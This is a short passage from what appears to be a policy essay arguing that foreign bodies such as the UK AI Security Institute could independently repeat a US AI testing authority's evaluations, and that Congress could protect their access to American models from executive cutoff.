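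Foreign institutions could provide a check that no American president controls. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could repeat a sample of the authority's tests and say publicly if it disagreed. Maggetti's findings about European networks give some reason to think such cooperation could also help the authority resist industry pressure. But the institute would need access to American models, which the Commerce Department might try to cut off with another letter like the one in June. Congress could prevent this by exempting named allied testers from such controls unless a security breach is proven.
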